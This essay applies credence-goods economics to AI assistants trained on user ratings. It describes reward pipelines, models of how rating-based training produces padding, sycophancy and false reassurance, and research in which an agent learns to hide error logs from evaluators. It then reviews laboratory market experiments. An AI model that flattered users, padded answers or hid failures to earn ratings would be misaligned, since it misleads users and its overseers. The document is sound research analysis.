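# What credence-goods evidence predicts for AI assistants trained on user ratings

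## Credence goods, satisfaction scores and how ratings train an assistant

A credence good is a good or service whose quality or necessity the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it, such as car repairs, medical treatment or legal advice. People go to experts because experts know more than they do, but this also makes it hard for them to tell whether the expert served them well. Since the 1970s, economists have learned a good deal about how experts treat clients who cannot check their work. AI assistants such as ChatGPT now give much of the same advice, and the companies that make them use customers' ratings to help train them and to help choose which version to release. How far the evidence about experts applies to AI assistants depends on what makes something a credence good and on how user ratings change a model.

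### What a buyer can judge

Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term "credence good" in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, extending the economist Phillip Nelson's classification of goods by when a buyer learns their quality. Clothes are a search good because the shopper can inspect them before paying. Wine is an experience good because the buyer learns its quality by drinking it. A car repair is a credence good because even when the car runs again, the owner does not know whether it needed everything the garage did.

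The clothes and wine examples come from *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011), which also describes a difference in how buyers benefit from quality. Each improvement in a wine makes it worth more to the drinker. A car repair is worth nothing unless it fixes the car, and more thorough work beyond that adds no value. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) gives the extreme case of a garage that replaces a whole engine when it needs only an adjustment. The owner gains nothing from the replacement and does not notice the difference, because the owner can observe only whether the problem has gone away.

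Chiu and Karni (2020) also observe, in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, that the customer can usually tell afterwards whether the service was sufficient, but not whether it was necessary. They add the condition that the person who diagnoses the problem also sells the cure, because doing both together is cheaper. An AI assistant does both too, deciding what the user needs and supplying it in a single reply.

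(Economists also use the term for things like dolphin-friendly tuna, where buyers know exactly what they want and never learn whether they got it. Advice belongs with the repairs, because there the client does not know what to ask for in the first place.)

### One leaking cooler

Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, use a car with a leaking cooler to define the ways an expert can mistreat a client. The leak comes from either a failed gasket, which is cheap to fix, or a failure of the whole cooler, which is expensive to fix. Only the mechanic can tell which it is.

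Suppose the mechanic fits a new cooler when a gasket would have stopped the leak. This is overtreatment, more service than the problem needs. If the mechanic fits only a gasket when the cooler is broken, that is undertreatment, too little service to solve the problem. The repair may hold for some days before the leak comes back, so an owner who pays on the spot sees a working car in both cases. In overcharging, the mechanic fits the gasket, which is all the car needs, but charges for a cooler. Overtreatment and undertreatment waste parts and labour, whereas overcharging only moves money from client to expert, at least until clients who fear it start putting off repairs or getting second opinions.

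Clients have two main protections. Verifiability means that the client can see which service the mechanic performed, though not whether it was the right one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer open their survey with the folk advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk, which keeps the mechanic from billing for a replacement that never happened. An owner who can read the damage on the old part may also catch an unnecessary replacement, but most owners can't. Liability means that the mechanic must solve the problem or bear the cost of failing, for instance by going unpaid if the leak returns. Liability alone rules out undertreatment but not overtreatment or overcharging, while verifiability alone rules out only overcharging.

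Dulleck and Kerschbamer argue that a dishonest mechanic will commit whichever fraud the customer's protections leave open. Suppose a car owner pays only if the car works, but cannot see what the mechanic did. The profitable fraud is then to do a cheap repair and bill for an expensive one, such as fitting a new cooler, because actually fitting the cooler would add to the garage's costs but not to the bill. If the owner asks for the old parts, the garage can no longer bill for a cooler it didn't fit. It will instead fit coolers nobody needs, provided they bring in more profit than the cheap repair.

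The three terms apply fairly easily to an AI assistant. A forty-step plan for a two-step problem is overtreatment. A reassuring reply that skips the one question that mattered is undertreatment. Claiming to have run tests it never ran is overcharging, even though the user receives no bill. Advice can also be the wrong kind for the client, such as a savings product that does not suit the saver, which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer call mistreatment.

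A satisfaction score is a client's rating of a service, which somebody uses to judge or reward the provider. If the garage asks the owner for a score out of five, the owner can base it on anything they noticed, for example that the car starts, the mechanic was friendly or the wait was short. The score cannot reflect whether the car needed a new cooler, because the owner does not know.

### From a click to a changed model

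A language model first learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next word, then becomes an assistant through post-training. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, describes post-training as a mixture of methods. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of ideal answers. They also use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers and trains it to produce answers that score well. The score, called the reward signal, may come from a second model that grades answers or from a function that compares them with a known correct answer.

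OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training loop. Developers give the model a prompt and have it write responses, rate those responses according to the reward signals, then update the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

Developers can feed users' clicks directly into this loop, counting a thumbs-up as a high score for the answer and a thumbs-down as a low one. But most answers get no click, and a model in training keeps producing new answers that no user has seen. So developers often train a reward model, which learns from past ratings to predict the rating a new answer would get and can score as many answers as training requires.

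*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) documents one such system at Meta in unusual detail. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press on a reply and choose a heart, and roughly one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers assembled a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the reply, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for no heart. They oversampled the hearts until these made up a tenth of the data; at the natural rate, that many hearts would correspond to about a hundred million messages. A reply without a heart is labelled 0 whether it gave the user exactly what they needed or bad advice.

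From these examples the team trained a reward model to predict the probability that a reply in a given conversation would receive a heart. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot's underlying model generated four candidate replies to each prompt, and the relevant reward model scored them. The team then trained the chatbot's model on the highest-scoring reply, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. This ran for around ten thousand steps.

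Companies use clicks again when deciding which version to ship. OpenAI's May 2025 account describes an A/B test in which a small number of users get the candidate version and the company looks at thumbs, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. Meta ran the same kind of test, with random assignment and at least a million prompts for each version. Han and colleagues also suggest using the reward model to screen new versions before any user sees them. Across ten versions of the chatbot, none directly optimised for hearts, the average predicted score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts each version later received. They recommend this screening only alongside separate checks on qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and safety, because on its own it mostly captures positive tone.

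A company could keep clicks out of training and still select for them by releasing whichever candidate model got the most clicks. The selection pressure would be much weaker than in training on clicks, because the company would be choosing among a handful of finished models rather than adjusting one model thousands of times.

### Ratings, engagement and the other signals

An engagement metric measures use, such as the length of a conversation or whether someone returns the next day, as a proxy for value. It covers every user, while ratings come only from the few who leave them. The two measures can also conflict. A user who gets a complete answer may leave a thumbs-up and not return for a week, while one who gets a confusing answer may send twenty more messages trying to sort it out. Han and colleagues mention continued conversation and next-day return as possible training signals, but warn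 that very long-term signals, such as whether users stay with the product, are much harder to model.

Ratings and engagement tend to move together. In Meta's data, a ten-percentage-point increase in a new user's first-day heart ratio was associated with 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up the odds were 5 percent higher, and for thumbs-down 7 percent lower. The regression controls for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but the correlation may still reflect little more than that people who like a product both click hearts and come back. Even so, Meta chose to train on hearts partly because they correlated with retention. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) ranks time spent and clicks below whether people got what they came for, but adds that the company does pay attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly.

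OpenAI and Meta have both combined user ratings with other reward signals. In May 2025 OpenAI said that when it sets reward signals, it considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. Its April 2025 update to GPT-4o included an additional signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, pleasing users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Meta gave its helpfulness reward a weight of 0.7 and its safety reward 0.3, then tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on users' heart reactions. The helpfulness and safety rewards came from annotators' comparisons of pairs of answers.

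User ratings are one of several influences on an assistant trained on them, and their strength depends on a weight the developer sets. Some of the other influences may share the weakness of user ratings, because an annotator who compares two answers to a tax question may not know more about tax than the person who asked it.

### Which requests are credence goods

*Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (2014) gives medical and legal advice as classic examples of credence goods, and *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) treats generative AI as a new participant in the markets for such services, including financial advice. There is little reason to think that advice stops being a credence good when a machine supplies it. Someone who asks whether a mole needs a doctor's attention, or whether a clause in a lease is enforceable, cannot assess the reply. Later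 events often don't show whether the advice was good. If the mole never causes trouble, the advice may have been right or the person may have been lucky. Personal advice is even harder to judge, since a person who leaves a job on an assistant's recommendation never sees how staying would have gone.

The same assistant also provides other kinds of goods. A redrafted email is nearly a search good, because the user can read it before sending it. Code that runs or fails at once is close to an experience good, but Dulleck and colleagues include the provision of software programs in their opening list of credence goods. Running a program shows whether it works on the inputs the user tried, but not whether it has a security hole or uses three hundred lines where thirty would do. A professional programmer could spot both problems by reading the code, just as a patient with medical training can sometimes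 judge a doctor's proposal, so whether an answer is a credence good depends partly on who is asking.

It is hard to say how much of an assistant's work falls into each class. Chatterji and colleagues classified about 1.1 million conversations from consumer ChatGPT accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. About 29 percent of messages sought practical guidance, which includes tutoring, how-to advice and health questions. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9 percent. Computer programming made up only 4.2 percent, but the study excludes business accounts, and Chatterji and colleagues think much programming had moved to other tools. The study sorted messages by topic, not by how easily the answers can be checked, and had no separate category for legal or financial questions, so its figures don't give a total for credence goods. They do suggest that requests with a quick mechanical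 test are a small part of what consumers ask for.

The study also used a classifier to detect signs of satisfaction or annoyance in each user's next message. Good reactions outnumbered bad ones by more than seven to one in self-expression, which covers small talk, personal reflection and role play. The ratio was 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for multimedia, mostly images. Users can see at a glance that a picture is wrong, and they soon notice when code fails. The ratios are roughly what we would expect if people react badly to the failures they can see, although harder tasks or more demanding users would also produce this pattern.

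### The argument by analogy

The case for applying evidence about human experts to assistants rests on matching up the parts of the two situations.

| | Human expert | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Car owner, patient, person with a legal problem | User |
| Expert | Mechanic, doctor, lawyer | The model, together with the company that trains it |
| Payment | Fees and repeat custom; for some professionals, satisfaction scores | Reward signal, drawn partly from thumbs data or engagement metrics; for the company, revenue and continued use |
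| Hidden information | What the problem needs, and often what the expert did | Whether the answer is correct, complete and right for this user |

The last row is not a perfect match. The basic economic models assume that the mechanic knows what the car needs, and an assistant may simply be wrong. The argument can do without that assumption, so long as the model is able to produce both better and worse answers and the ratings sometimes favour the worse ones. Spelled out, it runs:

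1. Clients of some experts cannot judge, even afterwards, whether they got the service they needed.
2. If an expert's reward depends on what clients perceive, mistreatment that looks as good as proper service earns as much, and mistreatment that looks better earns more.
3. Human experts respond to such rewards, and some of them mistreat their clients.
4. Users who ask an assistant for medical, legal, financial or personal advice are often unable to judge what they get.
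5. Developers reward assistants in part for what those users perceive, both in training and in choosing which version to release.
6. Reward in training shapes a model's behaviour in much the way that income shapes an expert's.
7. Nobody other than the user checks the answers often enough to take the reward away from those that only look good.
8. Therefore assistants will tend towards the kinds of mistreatment that human experts show, most of all where users judge least well.

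Two of these premises are in serious dispute. Premise 6 concerns motive. A model has no income and gains nothing by selling an unneeded cooler, but the company that trains it has to consider revenue. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports record daily and weekly user numbers and makes a case for advertising. Premise 7 concerns whether the work can be checked. A developer can log an assistant's work, run it again and pass it to a verifier (a person, program or model, other than the user, that checks whether an answer is right or needed). If premise 6 is false, the behaviour of mechanics is a poor guide to assistants on any request, whereas if premise 7 is false, the prediction fails only for requests where a verifier can establish what the user needed. That is much easier to establish for a sorting function than for a question about a marriage.

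## Theory: what an expert paid in ratings is rewarded for

Premise 2 of the argument, that mistreatment is rewarded more than proper service when it looks better, does not depend on how greedy the expert is. A small example with invented figures shows how this happens and how much training can enlarge the effect.

### Long answers to short questions

Suppose half of the questions an assistant gets need only a short answer and the other half need a long one. A long answer solves both kinds of problem. Solving the problem is worth 10 to the user, but having to read a long answer reduces that value by 2. Users don't know which kind of question they have asked, but they can tell when a short answer has failed, and they never give a failed answer a thumbs-up. They give a thumbs-up to 80 percent of long answers, which look thorough, and to 60 percent of correct short ones.

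| Invented figures | Thumbs-up rate | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer where a short one is enough | 0.60 | 10 |
| Long answer to either kind of question | 0.80 | 8 |
| Honest answering, on average | 0.70 | 9 |
| Always answering at length, on average | 0.80 | 8 |

An assistant that always answers at length gets better ratings than an honest one and leaves its users worse off. This is overtreatment in which users lose reading time instead of money. A company that compared the two versions in an A/B test would see only the thumbs-up rates, so it would release the one that leaves users worse off.

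The result depends on users liking long answers. If they found them tiresome and gave them a thumbs-up only half the time, honest answering would be rewarded most. So users' inability to judge what they needed leads to padding only if they also take more work as a sign of better work.

Training can turn a modest preference into a nearly fixed habit. In the standard version of a drift penalty like Meta's, developers subtract from the reward a number called beta multiplied by a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved. The best policy under that rule has a simple form:

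odds after training = odds before training × exp(rating gap / beta)

On questions that need only a short answer, users rate long answers 0.2 higher than short ones. With a beta of 0.05, training multiplies the odds of a long answer by exp(0.2/0.05), or about 55. Users' modest preference for long answers thus moves a model from giving them half the time to about 98 percent of the time. Across all questions (assuming that the model always answered the harder ones at length), the thumbs-up rate rises from 0.75 to nearly 0.80, while the value to the user falls from 8.5 to about 8.0.

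A stronger penalty lowers the share of long answers, to 88 percent with a beta of 0.1 and 73 percent with 0.2. Giving ratings less weight also lowers it. If ratings made up 0.3 of the reward, the highest weight Meta tried, and the other rewards did not depend on length, a beta of 0.05 would give 77 percent. The formula describes the end point of perfect optimisation, whereas real training stops earlier and relies on a reward model's imperfect predictions of ratings. Still, it shows that we can't infer the size of the effect from the size of users' preference alone.

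Suppose half of the users know enough to recognise padding, and give an unneeded long answer a thumbs-up only 50 percent of the time. If the model can distinguish the two groups by their wording, training with a beta of 0.05 leads it to pad 12 percent of its answers to the knowledgeable users and 98 percent of its answers to everyone else. If it can't, the average gap is 0.05 and it pads 73 percent of its answers to both groups, so the knowledgeable users get more padding because of the other users' ratings.

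### Reassurance and return visits

Unlike a padded answer, false reassurance leaves the user's problem unsolved. Suppose a tenant asks whether a clause in the lease will cost them their deposit, and it will. The unwelcome truth gets a thumbs-up 50 percent of the time. False reassurance gets one 80 percent of the time if the tenant hasn't discovered the mistake before rating, and never if they have. If a share s of tenants discover the mistake in time, false reassurance averages 0.8 × (1 − s), which is higher than the truth's 0.5 as long as s is below 37.5 percent.

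The outcome depends on how many failures surface before the user rates the answer. The tenant will probably rate it within a minute and lose the deposit a year later. With a beta of 0.05 and an even starting split, the trained assistant would reassure more than 99 percent of the time if no failures surfaced before the rating, 77 percent if 30 percent did, and 12 percent if 50 percent did. Undertreatment can therefore be the best-rated service when its failures take time to show, and the worst-rated when they show at once.

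Engagement metrics also reward incomplete answers, because a user whose problem is solved has less reason to return. Suppose that 30 percent of users come back the next day after a complete answer, and 50 percent after an answer that leaves out one step. Training on return visits then favours the incomplete answer by 0.2, the same gap that produced the padding. In *Bad Reputation in Relational Contracting*, Deb, Pai and Mitchell model an expert who wants to keep the client for as long as possible, whether or not the expert is able to help. Repeat business can also reward experts for telling clients what they want to hear. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, a study of vehicle emission inspections in California, found that drivers were 30 percent more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. The incentive to leave out a step is strongest when users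 attribute the gap to the problem itself, since users who blame the assistant may leave for good.

### Yes men

The users in these examples rate what they see without asking why they got it. Economists have studied more sophisticated clients and employers and found that their approval can still be a bad way to reward an expert.

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, modelled a firm that pays workers on a supervisor's subjective judgement. As Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* describes the model, a boss wants to know some number, such as the best value for part of a design. An employee can estimate it, more accurately with more work, and the boss has a rougher estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can check the employee's report only against that rougher estimate, and so pays according to how close the two are.

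This does reward effort, because a report close to the truth will tend to be close to the boss's estimate too. If the employee has no idea what the boss thinks, their honest finding is also their best guess at the boss's view. But if the employee gets a hint, the report that pays best lies somewhere between the honest finding and the hint. An employee who knew the boss's view exactly would do best to repeat it, and the boss would learn nothing. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay altogether to keep its workers honest.

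Users of an assistant often supply the hint themselves. Someone who writes "my landlord can't keep the deposit for this, right?" has shown the assistant which answer matches their own estimate. If they never learn the truth, their rating can reflect little more than whether the assistant gave that answer. Higher scores for answers that fit the hint are enough to train the model to give them, even if it has no desire to please anyone.

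Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute the conclusion about pay. They show that an optimally designed contract can get the worker both to make the effort and to report truthfully. A thumbs-up is far from such a contract, so their result doesn't justify training on raw ratings. But it does suggest that a developer who can design the reward need not accept flattery to get useful feedback.

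An adviser may lean towards the client's expectations even when the two want nearly the same thing. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who shares the client's preferences, except that the adviser puts no value on what the client would gain by turning every proposal down. When that gain is moderate, the adviser recommends the project that looks better to the client, even in cases where both would be better off with another. *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024), a lecture at MIT, describes a similar result by the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein about financial advisers who want to look smart. If the market already thinks that asset A is much more likely to be the right choice, an adviser who names A looks smarter than one who names B. Advisers whose own research favours B may therefore name A anyway.

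### Clients who don't complain

A thumbs-down is a kind of complaint, and there is a separate theory of complaints. Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, considers officials who decide whether a client gets a benefit such as a visa, a medical procedure or avoiding arrest. The client wants the benefit whether or not they should have it. The official studies the case and reaches the right view with probability q. Superiors can investigate at a cost, and an investigation that succeeds always finds the truth. The official loses pay only if the investigation shows that she was wrong.

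Clients complain when an official wrongly refuses them, but not when she wrongly approves them. So an official who thinks she should refuse has to compare two risks. If she refuses, she is wrong with probability 1 − q, and then faces a complaint and perhaps an investigation. If she gives in, she is wrong with probability q, but only a routine check would reveal it. She will refuse honestly only if

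(1 − q) × share of complaints investigated ≤ q × share of approvals checked

Every complaint in the model is justified, so it makes sense to investigate all of them. If an official is right 90 percent of the time, only a tenth of honest approvals are mistakes, and if the cost of checking rises with the square of the checking rate, it makes sense to check only a tenth of them. When she is 90 percent sure that a client should not get the benefit, refusing carries a 10 percent risk of a penalty (0.1 × 1) and approving carries a 9 percent risk (0.9 × 0.1), so approving is safer. Prendergast shows that under the same cost assumption this holds for every official who is less than certain.

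In the model, the best remedy is for superiors to ignore some justified complaints and check more approvals than the errors in them would seem to warrant. If an official is right 60 percent of the time, superiors should investigate about 79 percent of complaints rather than all of them, and check about 53 percent of approvals rather than 40 percent.

Los Angeles may have run something like the opposite experiment. Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective* describes Prendergast's follow-up study of the city's police, who investigated 50 to 70 percent of complaints before 1998 and all of them from then on. Narcotics arrests fell by half between 1998 and 2001, and officers began staying in their cars instead of confronting suspects, which Prendergast calls "drive and wave". The department had also raised its penalties after a scandal over its anti-gang squad, so it is hard to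 tell how much of the change came from the handling of complaints.

Ratings are in one respect a harsher form of oversight than Prendergast's complaints, because a thumbs-down can lower an answer's score even if the answer was right, whereas his official suffers only if somebody investigates and finds an error. Ratings are also less informative, because buyers of credence goods often miss even the errors that hurt them, whereas Prendergast's clients know what they deserve and keep quiet when an error favours them.

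Client feedback can still be useful. In *Consumers and Agency Problems*, Prendergast (2002) argues that it improves results when clients want roughly what the expert's employer wants, and can make them worse when they don't. A user who rates a redrafted email probably wants what the developer wants, a good email. But a user who hopes to hear that a mole is harmless may not give a high rating to the answer that serves them best.

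### The honest mechanic who avoids engines

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) shows that concern for reputation can lead an expert to provide too little service as well as too much. In Wolitzky's account of the model, a mechanic serves a long series of motorists, each of whom comes once. Each car is equally likely to need a new engine or a tune-up, and only the mechanic can tell which. An honest mechanic wants what the customer wants, but there is a small chance that the mechanic is a crook who replaces every engine. Motorists can see the mechanic's past repairs, but not whether the cars needed them.

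Enough engine replacements in a row will convince motorists that a mechanic is a crook. If it takes 100, an honest mechanic who has replaced 99 in a row, all of them necessary, has a reason not to replace the next one even when the car needs it. Doing a tune-up instead would prove that he is no crook, but this customer would get the wrong repair. The customer can work this out too, and stays away. The 99th replacement would therefore lose the mechanic his future business, so he will be tempted to avoid that one as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier replacement, and in the end the honest mechanic gets almost no work.

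A mechanic is tempted to do the wrong repair only if he cares enough about future business. Suppose a correct repair gives both mechanic and motorist a payoff of u, and a wrong one gives both −w. If motorists always hire mechanics they know to be honest, a mechanic gains from doing the wrong repair once he values the next period at more than (u + w)/(2u + w) of the current one. With u = 1 and w = 2, this threshold is three-quarters.

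*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) found that the problem persists when motorists also learn how the repairs turned out, as long as this information is not perfectly accurate. The problem arises because the right service sometimes looks like the mark of a bad expert. For an assistant, that service might be advising users to see a lawyer. Some users need this advice, but an evasive assistant gives it to everyone, so users may learn to give it low ratings. Training on their ratings would then remove the advice from answers where it was needed. Similarly, if users came to see long answers as padded, training on ratings could make answers too short.

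The total collapse of the business probably doesn't carry over to assistants. It depends on customers who come only once and care only about their own repair, and Ely and Välimäki also show that such losses can be avoided when all parties have long-run objectives. Many users come back and would gain from letting the assistant build a record. The pressure to avoid correct answers that look suspicious requires only that users give such answers lower ratings.

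### Rating what the evaluator can see

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), a computer science paper, reaches a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements supply the reward. It analyses the case where those people see only part of what happened. The paper gives the example of ChatGPT users, who rate answers without seeing the web pages that the model read. The same mathematics applies to a credence good if the part the evaluator doesn't see is whether the answer is correct.

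In the model, an evaluator sees a record of events and forms a belief about what happened. They judge the record by averaging the value of each possibility, weighted by how likely they think it is. Standard training treats this judgement as if it were about the events themselves, so it favours the behaviour that looks best to the evaluator on average, which may not be the best behaviour.

Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong, both by comparing the model's policy (how it behaves) with a reference policy. In deceptive inflation, evaluators overestimate the model's policy by more on average than they do the reference, and they score it higher. In overjustification, they underestimate it by less on average, but it gives them less real value. They prove that if the same course of events always produces the same record, a policy that evaluators wrongly judge to be best must show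 at least one of these faults when compared with a policy that is actually best but that evaluators don't judge to be best.

The invented examples show both overjustification and deceptive inflation. Suppose a thumbs-up rate of 0.8 means that users think an answer was worth 8. Users then think correct short answers are worth 6, when they are really worth 10. An assistant that answers everything at length removes that underestimate but gives users less real value, which is overjustification. Deceptive inflation occurs when a tenant thinks false reassurance is worth 8, though it is worth nothing.

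*When Your AIs Deceive You* uses examples in which an agent installs software. In one, the agent can hide the error messages from a failed installation, leaving the log empty. It learns to do this if the evaluator doesn't suspect it strongly enough. In another, a successful installation normally leaves no message. If the evaluator distrusts an empty log, the agent learns to print long logs, even though the evaluator would prefer not to read them.

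In small simulations with an artificial evaluator, Lang and colleagues gave the learning algorithm a correct account of what the evaluator saw and believed. The algorithm then found the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary training had missed it. The remaining failure was in the task with the hidden errors, where a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing messages. The feedback therefore can't reveal how much the evaluator objects to the suppression.

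An evaluator who knew exactly how the model behaves, and reasoned perfectly, would not be fooled on average. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, but it suggests a possible correction. If an assistant answered everything at length, users might notice and stop taking length as a sign of care. New ratings would then weaken the incentive to pad answers, though a reward model trained on old ratings would still reward length. Experience helps users less with false reassurance, because many never find out that it was false.

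### Six predictions

The models support six predictions about assistants trained or selected using user ratings. Each applies only when its condition holds.

- P1, excess work: assistants will give longer answers and do more than the problem needs. The condition is that users can't tell how much they needed and take more for better. It would count against P1 if users rated longer answers higher and training on those ratings still produced no increase in unneeded work.

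- P2, agreement with the client: answers will lean towards what the user already believes or hopes. For this to happen, the assistant must have some clue to the user's view, and users must rate agreement above correction. Suppose researchers change only the opinion that a user states, leaving the facts alone. If training on ratings does not make the answers shift more with that opinion, P2 is wrong.

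- P3, shortfalls that surface late: assistants will fall short most where the failure shows only after the user has rated the answer. This requires an inadequate answer to look at least as good as an adequate one when the user clicks. Training on ratings should therefore do more harm to slow-surfacing advice than to tasks that fail at once, and finding equal effects on both would tell against the prediction.

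- P4, targeting of clients who judge least well: the users who are worst at judging an answer will get the worst treatment. The model has to be able to infer from the conversation who those users are. If it can, and novices still get no more padding, flattery or false reassurance than experts who ask the same thing, then P4 fails. Where it can't, the theory predicts that everyone gets the same mixture.

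- P5, scores that fail to show the harm: ratings will hold steady or rise while the real value of the answers falls. This follows when the scores used to judge the assistant rest on the same impressions that trained it. If users' ratings reliably dropped whenever independent measures of quality dropped, developers could trust the ratings, and P5 would be false.

- P6, outcome liability and independent checks helping more than visible records: a log by itself rules out only overcharging, so making the reward depend on the outcome, or having a verifier judge what the user needed, should reduce mistreatment more. The condition is that somebody can establish the outcome or the need at a reasonable cost. P6 would be in trouble if records alone worked as well. In ordinary markets, oversight may also fail to help the client for another reason. Hu and Lei (2023), in *Credibility in Credence Goods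 Markets*, find that monitoring what an expert discloses generally doesn't benefit the client when the expert sets the prices, because the expert can price away the gain. An assistant paid in ratings has no price to raise.

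## Laboratory markets and undercover customers

Most controlled experiments on credence goods study experts who receive money, rather than ratings, from each client. In the laboratory, students play the sellers and customers while researchers vary the rules of the market. In the field, researchers send undercover customers to taxi drivers, garages, dentists and repair shops, often with a problem whose proper solution the researchers already know.

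### A market with two kinds of problem

Dulleck and colleagues ran the first large laboratory market of this kind, with 936 students who played for real money. Each group had four sellers and four customers, who could trade in each of 16 rounds. In every round, each customer had either a minor or a major problem, with equal probability, and didn't know which. The minor treatment cost the seller 2 and solved only the minor problem. The major treatment cost 6 and solved either. The customer received 10 if the problem was solved and nothing otherwise.

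The seller first posts a whole-number price for each treatment. If the customer declines, each gets 1.6. If the customer accepts, the seller learns which problem the customer has, supplies one of the treatments and charges one of the posted prices. The customer then learns what they earned, and so whether the problem is solved.

If the customer has no protection, a seller who cares only about money will always supply the minor treatment and charge the higher price. The minor treatment works half the time, so it is worth 5 to the customer on average. The customer will accept only if the price leaves them at least 1.6 of that, which makes 3 the highest possible whole-number price. At that price the seller makes only 1, less than the 1.6 from not trading, so theory predicts no trade.

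Under liability the seller has to solve the problem. Providing an unneeded major treatment would raise the seller's costs by 4 without raising revenue, because the seller can charge the higher price anyway. So the seller provides the right treatment and always bills for the major one. Customers are sure of getting 10 and will pay up to 8. Treatments cost the seller 4 on average, which leaves a profit of 4. Customers with a minor problem pay for a major treatment they didn't get, but everyone still gains from trading.

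Under verifiability the seller must charge for the treatment supplied, so the seller chooses whichever treatment is more profitable. At prices of 6 for the minor treatment and 8 for the major one, the seller earns 4 on the minor and 2 on the major, and will always supply the minor one. At 4 and 10 the seller will always supply the major one. At 6 and 10 the profit is 4 either way, so the seller has no reason to withhold what the customer needs. Customers can work this out from the posted prices. They will pay at most 3 if they expect the minor treatment every time, which leaves the seller a profit of 1, and at most 8 if they expect the major one, which leaves a profit of 2. They will also accept prices of 6 and 10, because they expect to get the right treatment and pay 8 on average. The seller therefore earns the most by posting 6 and 10, and every customer gets the right treatment.

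In theory, either protection is enough. Dulleck and colleagues tested all four combinations of the two in four kinds of market. In the basic market, the computer paired customers with anonymous sellers at random. In the other three, customers could recognise sellers they had met before, choose among four sellers by price, or do both.

| Percent | Basic market | Recognisable sellers | Choice of sellers | Both |
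|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trade:** no protection | 45 | 63 | 73 | 85 |
| Liability | 82 | 76 | 99 | 98 |
| Verifiability | 50 | 60 | 88 | 93 |
| Liability and verifiability | 82 | 76 | 98 | 99 |
| **Undertreatment:** no protection | 53 | 56 | 73 | 64 |
| Verifiability | 60 | 38 | 53 | 36 |
| **Overtreatment:** no protection | 6 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Liability | 3 | 8 | 6 | 13 |
| Verifiability | 5 | 12 | 13 | 19 |
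| Liability and verifiability | 3 | 7 | 12 | 9 |
| **Overcharging:** no protection | 88 | 62 | 79 | 62 |
| Liability | 75 | 70 | 70 | 66 |

The undertreatment rate covers customers with a major problem, and the rates for the other two kinds of fraud cover customers with a minor one. The table leaves out combinations where the rules made that kind of fraud impossible.

In the basic market, liability raised trade from 45 to 82 percent and the share of possible gains achieved from 18 to 84 percent. With verifiability alone, trade was 50 percent and gains were 16 percent, neither statistically different from having no protection. Liability raised the average bill from 7.08 to 7.77, but customers earned about twice as much as without it.

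These results support P6, the prediction that outcome liability helps more than visible records. But the conditions were ideal, because the rules of the game prevented sellers from undertreating. Outside the laboratory, someone has to establish that a treatment failed, and Dulleck and colleagues point out that it would be hard to prove in court that a patient is still in pain.

The experiment offers less support for P1, excess work. Overtreatment was rare in the basic market, mainly because sellers seldom posted prices that made it profitable. Dulleck and colleagues think overtreatment is more common in medicine because patients don't pay the full cost, doctors often can't set their own prices, and doctors unsure of a diagnosis may do extra work to avoid being sued. Whether experts do too much or too little seems to depend on which benefits them.

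### Why seeing the treatment did not help

Verifiability failed partly because sellers chose the wrong prices. When customers could see the treatment, about 95 percent of the price pairs made the minor treatment more profitable, and only about 4 percent made the two equally profitable. Under verifiability alone, sellers most often posted prices of 6 and 8, which they did 38 percent of the time. These prices look fair because an honest seller and a customer would each make 3 on average, but the seller earns 2 more from the minor treatment, whatever the customer needs.

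Even the few sellers who posted prices that made both treatments equally profitable gave the major treatment to 40 percent of the customers who needed only the minor one. Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck (2016), in *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods*, attribute this to sellers' differing motives. At prices of 4 and 8, for example, the seller makes 2 from either treatment, while a customer with a minor problem makes 6 from the minor treatment and 2 from the major one. A seller who resents earning less than the customer can equalize their earnings, without losing money, by supplying the major treatment.

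To test the explanation, they ran new markets with fixed prices and looked at what sellers supplied. Fewer than a quarter of sellers behaved as the standard theory assumes, maximising their own earnings and doing what was best for the customer when their options earned them the same amount. The choices of a large majority fitted either a wish to increase total earnings or a dislike of inequality, and a minority were spiteful or competitive. These other motives can only worsen outcomes under verifiability, where the theory predicts the best possible result, and can only improve them without any protection, where it predicts the worst. They make little difference under liability, because sellers can't undertreat and unneeded work costs them money without hurting the customer.

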